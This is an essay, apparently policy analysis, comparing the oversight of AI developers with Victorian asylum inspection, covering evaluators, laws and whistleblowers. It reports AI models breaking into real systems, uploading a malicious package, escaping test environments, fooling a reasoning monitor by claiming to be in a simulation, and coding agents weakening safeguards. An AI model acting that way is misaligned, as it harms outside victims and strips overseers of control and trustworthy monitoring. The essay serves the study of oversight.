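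In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

The first search missed a fourth break-in. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, which was going to investigate the other three. It had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had not yet examined anything, but preparing for its investigation had made Anthropic look at files it had overlooked.

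The new monitoring might still have missed the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The later suspension of live access suggests that Haiku had permission to use the web. If so, filling in a form would not have triggered the classifier.

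Other monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the three main break-ins, they caught two but missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. But Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

The company's first explanation was also too generous. In July it said the break-ins were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. After more work it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. It admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin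 that Anthropic had given Congress the milder explanation in a letter and later had to correct it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for some weeks legislators had only the company's account.

Having to write a regular report can bring out failures even before an evaluator reads it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against help with bioweapons had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict.

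### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent of the company and own no shares in it. It also names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is open to question because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help clients use Claude.

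According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings under the new terms. The company can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, perhaps for good reasons, but a threshold is a weaker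 safeguard if the company it binds can change it.

The new access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment much more in the November assessment than in the lightweight October review, for which METR saw far less but published everything it wanted to.

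Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Each company approved what METR could disclose about it. An evaluator that sees several developers can tell whether one is unusually careless, which a board that oversees only one company cannot easily do.

### What the law requires

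California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to hire any.

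A company writes its own framework, so it can promise less. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding rules on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed (Mowshowitz).

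New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows fifteen days.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power to investigate AI developers directly. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice that calls for developers of the most powerful models to use outside evaluators in many cases.

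The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI in general) is a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026. Its signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

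| Scheme | Outside access | What the public sees | Largest penalty | Whistleblowers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None required | Safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation | Protects safety staff who report grave dangers | Companies comply; the state enforces |
| RAISE Act | None required | Similar documents, plus a state office's annual report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | General labour law only | Companies, including charges that fund the office |
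| EU AI Act | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | Limited; developers send most safety documents to the AI Office in confidence | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower directive | Companies comply; the EU funds the AI Office |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Depends on each company's terms | None | No legal protection | Companies hire their own auditors |

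The largest fine under SB 53 for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers, and a smaller percentage for larger companies. The European fine rises with turnover, so it is more likely to outweigh the profit from breaking a promise.

The state laws would probably not have exposed the summer's incidents. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model if they show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Philadelphia tip injured nobody, and neither did the break-ins, as far as anyone knows. The fifteen-day reporting period also starts only when the company discovers an incident, so the law would not penalise Anthropic for taking two months to notice one.

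Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers, but none of the three main bills had become law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would arrange evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards.

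Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That rule might have covered the break-ins. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for eighteen months, and its terms on publication, whistleblowers and funding could change before a vote.

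Anthropic has circulated its own bill. The version that Politico published in October would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because of the state laws it would have overridden. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state law, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

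### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees can see things that no evaluator has thought to ask about, but they can risk a lot by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company, as Kelsey Piper reported for Vox. OpenAI dropped the threat after her article.

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a breach of the law, but developing a dangerous model may not be illegal. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting employees who work on safety risks if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these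 reports and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

The protection is narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who had found the false police tip in July would have had trouble showing that it met this definition. The protection also covers only staff who work on safety, so other engineers would have to rely on California's general labour law. In Europe, since August 2026, the whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, whatever their job.

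### Cost, secrecy, expertise and capture

Developers often object that oversight laws bring paperwork and delay, which are hardest on small companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely spare small companies by putting most of their duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. Six visiting researchers also cost a company like Anthropic very little. Waiting for permission to release a model could be much more expensive, but none of the laws in force makes a developer wait. The MONITOR Act would, so the objection applies most strongly to that bill.

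A shortage of experts is harder to fix. Anthropic's search for further break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If METR's six staff each read one a minute for seven hours a day, 250 days a year, they would need more than fourteen years to finish. In practice they have to use AI to read most of the material, and the Mythos 5 case shows that a model's excuses can mislead a monitor. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, which is in talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes). Governments and evaluators can train more people, but they have to compete for those people with companies that pay in shares.

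In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. An accountant checks a company's books against agreed rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Models may also do well on alignment tests because they learned to pass them in training. Cotra wants developers to publish their evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. If evaluators see the evidence in private and publish only their conclusions, outsiders cannot learn much from the evaluators' mistakes.

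Anthropic answers that some of the information would help criminals or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold evidence of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, since the public has a strong interest in knowing that. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the withheld information. SB 53 already requires developers to explain the redactions in their published documents and keep the full versions for five years.

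*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to step aside. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives them. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

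METR's record is better than this suggests. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in March, May and October, and in October the company still had a veto. It also published the facts about its social ties that Gyges uses against it. But it has not yet told Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to keep using, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

A company could not dismiss government evaluators so easily, but they can still be captured. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff, despite their legal authority, deferred too much to the bankers they were supposed to challenge. Moving evaluators between companies every few years might reduce this deference, but each new team would need months to learn the company's systems.

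## Which conditions differ between asylum visitors and AI safety boards?

Two bodies oversaw every county asylum. The visiting committee could dismiss the superintendent, but it also managed the asylum, so it was judging its own work. The Commissioners in Lunacy were independent of the asylum but could do little except report on it. Oversight of AI developers is similarly split between power and independence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model, and Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the directors. METR has no authority over either company, but it has had staff working inside Anthropic since October 2026.

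### Six tests and five overseers

The table applies the six tests of a working board, which came from cases such as Ely Hospital and Ben & Jerry's. "Documented" means the public record supports a judgement, "disputed" means informed people disagree about it, and "unknown" means outsiders have too little evidence to judge.

| Test | Visiting committee | Commissioners in Lunacy | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | METR at Anthropic |
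|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Partly (documented) | Partly (documented) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (documented) |
| Power | Yes (documented) | Partly (disputed) | Yes (documented) | Partly (disputed) | No (documented) |
| Independent appointment | No (documented) | Yes (documented) | Partly (disputed) | Yes (documented) | Partly (disputed) |
| Resources | No (documented) | No (documented) | Unknown | Unknown | Partly (documented) |
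| Charter that is hard to amend | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) | Partly (documented) | Partly (disputed) | No (documented) |
| Audience able to act | Partly (documented) | Partly (documented) | Yes (documented) | Partly (documented) | Partly (documented) |

The visiting committees had ample power, backed by an Act of Parliament, but their asylums still filled with long-stay patients. This power did little good when the magistrates who held it had no expert staff and seldom looked closely.

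METR has almost the opposite strengths. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. But access does not always bring understanding. Although anyone could recognise that an asylum had no night watch, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

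METR's independence is disputed because of its reliance on companies' cooperation as well as its staff's friendships. When it studied four companies early in 2026, it tried not to invite safety comparisons between them. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could silently leave the process and that it had withheld unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. If the comment is accurate, METR had seen enough to compare the companies but could not do so publicly without risking those relationships.

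OpenAI's committee best meets the condition about audience, because two attorneys general can take the company to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments, according to a news item on the same page as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The state wants a court to order safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had raised any of these incidents before the state did.

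The unknown conditions all concern information and resources, the areas where the Commissioners struggled most. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many staff their overseers have and which safety warnings reached those overseers in time to act.

In principle, METR and the trust could make up for each other's weaknesses, since METR can discover a problem and the trustees can replace directors who ignore it. The Victorian overseers had the same opportunity when the Commissioners noticed the missing night watch in Worcestershire. The visiting committee had the power to appoint one, but full cover took nineteen years. The committee had no deadline for answering the Commissioners, and Anthropic is not known to have one for answering METR.

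### Who suffers, and who is believed?

Asylum patients could not leave and seldom found anyone to believe them, whereas AI companies' customers can leave easily. But customers mostly notice how well a model works for them, and a model that is dangerous to other people may be extremely useful to the person paying for it. The prospect of losing customers therefore gives companies more reason to fix poor service than to reduce hidden risks.

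The victims of an AI accident may have no connection with the company, which makes some of them much better witnesses than asylum patients were. Hugging Face had its own engineers and records, and it made the attack public itself. Another victim was the company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By contrast, a patient at the Northampton asylum needed a campaigner's help before inspectors looked into his complaint.

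Politicians responded quickly to the incidents. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of state AI laws called them "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). On 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the escape, METR's president gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). After Montagu Lomax's book on the asylums came out, Parliament took nine years to pass the Mental Treatment Act. But Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, so the quick response has so far consisted mainly of hearings and statements.

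Outsiders are also limited as witnesses because they don't know what a developer is about to do and may not know what it has already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company has notified everyone affected by its models' four break-ins. Some of them may not have known until they were notified, which in one case was at least seven months after the break-in.

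Testing an AI model can harm outsiders, a problem the Commissioners never had when they inspected asylum wards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute made the incident public and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

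### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 1,134 signers that day. A week later, a US congressman's statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), put the number above 1,300. Figures reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* show that signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.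 These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

The OpenAI staff who defeated their board in November 2023 made up nearly the whole workforce and threatened to leave, while the signers of 2026 were a small minority and made no threats.

Many of the AI workers who signed the statement were also in charge. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had signed, including Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement. A statement puts little pressure on a chief executive who has signed it, so this one is weak evidence that staff can restrain their managers, though it is much better evidence that people who work closely with the technology are worried about it.

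The signers wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They looked to the government for help and did not mention the companies' own boards. In September, Pachocki went further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

Staff at AI developers had already organised in June 2024, when current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which named the loss of control of AI systems among the risks. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a later dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI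 employees urged their own companies to resist similar pressure. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

AI researchers probably risk less by speaking up than asylum staff did, because other companies are eager to hire them. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names. Some may have feared for their jobs, and others may have wanted privacy.

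### Poor asylums and rich companies

Ratepayers kept the asylums short of money, which left them with crowded wards and too few staff. AI developers have plenty of money, most of it from investors who expect a return. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's October filing that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand and had committed about $800 billion to computing. An updated filing on 2 November listed total future spending commitments of about $895 billion, according to Fortune (November 2026).

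Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At that rate it would take thirteen years to earn $895 billion, even if the company paid for nothing else. Anthropic presumably expects its revenue to rise well above that rate, since it was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. But the company has promised to pay for computers that it can afford only if sales keep rising. That commitment increases what it would gain by breaking a safety promise, and much of the increase has come since the founders designed the trust.

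Because of the founders' control, public shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's directors, as Lichtenberg explains, but they can still put financial pressure on the company by selling their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned before the listing that the company's public benefit duties might lead some investors to value it less. A lower share price would hurt employees who own shares and make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

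A halt may cost less than these sums suggest, because researchers can use the same computers for other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that on 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this class of model fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work OpenAI examined. Use for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

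This should make it easier for a committee to halt a dangerous model, but it also means that halting one model hardly slows the company. Asylum doctors had made a comparable switch from strait-waistcoats to sedatives. The switch at OpenAI may have been harmless, since the other models were presumably less dangerous, but a committee that asked only about Astra would not find out whether it was.

AI developers can also afford good oversight. A hundred expert staff at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If an AI company's oversight board were short of staff, that would therefore be by choice.

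Competition between companies is a harder problem, and one that asylum visitors did not face. A county that fed its patients well did not lose them to the next county. Axios describes the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would do better if they paused together. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gains 0 and its rival gains 4. Each company then does better by carrying on, whether its rival pauses (4 instead of 3) or carries on (1 instead of 0), so both carry on and gain 1.

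A board can force its own company to pause but not the rival, so in this example a pause would turn a gain of 1 into 0. Even a board that cares about humanity and not about profit faces Jared Kaplan's objection that stopping alone would help nobody. Visiting committees did not have this problem, because a committee that appointed a night attendant knew its own patients would be safer whatever other counties did.

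### Decades and months

The county asylums grew over decades, so a visiting committee that met regularly had plenty of time to notice, though each year's growth may have looked unremarkable.

AI research is changing much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes reports that the proportion rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increases may not be due entirely to better agents.

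The amount of work to oversee is also growing. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 days' work for every day of human work. The Commissioners' workload grew over half a century, slowly enough that Parliament could have hired more inspectors. OpenAI's committee has part-time members and may have only months to adapt.

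Reviews of AI models can be out of date by the time they are published. METR's November verdict on Anthropic's models came nearly four months after the date it covered. That delay would hardly have mattered in an asylum, where the same patients were usually still on the same wards.

Inspectors can also come at the wrong stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to put its own evaluators inside companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the order of events supports it. Apollo also warns about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The licensed house in South Wales needed an attendant at Neath station to learn that inspectors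 were coming, whereas a model may be able to recognise an inspection from the test itself.

AI agents can interfere with the means of inspection. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for detecting bad behaviour by AI. Asylum patients could not alter a Commissioner's notes, although attendants could hide things from him.

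AI developers can also correct problems faster than asylums could. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. No visiting committee could have rebuilt an overcrowded asylum in that time. AI systems also leave detailed records. Anthropic could search all of its transcripts for break-ins it might have missed, while the Commissioners had time to read only some of an asylum's case books. These records should give an AI overseer a large advantage if the company hands them over.

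### Where the comparison fails

Asylum overseers were supposed to protect people inside the institution, while an AI company's overseers mainly protect people outside it. Asylums failed many of their patients by confining them, but an AI developer is more likely to cause harm by releasing a system or by using it carelessly before release.

A developer can also copy, retrain or switch off a model, so its control over its technology is very different from a superintendent's control over inmates. Some of the worst features of asylum life, such as the loss of the habits people needed to live elsewhere, have no useful counterpart in an AI company. The comparison is between the overseers, and treating the models as patients makes it misleading.

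The asylum record also can't tell us how likely an AI board is to fail. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows why. After f failures in n similar cases, it estimates the chance that the next case will fail as

(f + 1) / (n + 2).

If the whole asylum system counts as one case that failed, the estimated failure rate is two in three, but with so little evidence, plausible values run from about 16 to 99 per cent. If all 97 public asylums of 1914 count separately and every one failed, the estimate rises to 98 in 99. This second estimate is less precise than it looks, because the asylums worked under the same laws and the same inspectors and so were not 97 independent trials.

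Even the wide range understates the method's uncertainty, because the asylums are a well-known example of failed oversight. Someone who started from Denmark's industrial foundations would get a much more optimistic answer. AI boards may not belong with either group. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure", which is a good reason to be cautious about any precedent.

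### Why AI boards might do worse

The most worrying difference is that oversight of the asylums depended heavily on scandal. At Bethlem, and later at Ely, someone outside the board exposed the harm and the authorities then acted. This can work when the harm is visible and limited enough for an inquiry to follow. If an AI developer lost control of a system that could do huge damage, an inquiry might come too late to help.

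An AI board may therefore have to act before anyone has been hurt, on evidence that even the company's researchers interpret differently. It might have to stop work the company considers essential. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed. A board that objected to this work would oppose the founders and the staff's financial interests while competitors carried on. The asylums' visiting committees faced much less pressure and still failed to provide enough attendants.

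Some critics doubt that oversight could work at all against systems that improve themselves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, complained that "Pacing the Frontier" was too mild and said of its call for stronger oversight, "Oversight might sound nice, but how does it solve the problem?" His objection applies to future systems, and nobody has shown that they will be impossible to control. But asylum inspectors knew what a well-run ward looked like, while METR cannot yet say what evidence would prove that a highly capable model was safe.

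### Why they might do better

The best reason for optimism about AI safety boards is that powerful people already want to prevent the harm. Overcrowding in the asylums hurt paupers, but it saved ratepayers money and embarrassed few people. An AI company whose agents attack other businesses faces lawsuits, hostile customers and frightened staff, and its executives may be frightened too. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

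The companies also changed their behaviour within weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training. Its contributions to safety and alignment research rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and the company attributed the rise partly to the attack. The figure is only a rough guide to where researchers put their effort. Anthropic tightened its own testing and gave METR closer access.

AI boards also have some tools that the Commissioners lacked. OpenAI's committee, for example, can stop a release without asking a minister. An overseer with the company's records, enough expert staff and the authority to halt a model could find and correct a fault in days.

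But managers appear to have led most of the changes that followed the summer's incidents, and they had good reasons of their own for them. OpenAI's committee has delayed releases, but its chair says nobody resisted. We can't tell from this what would happen if managers badly wanted to release a model and the overseers said no.
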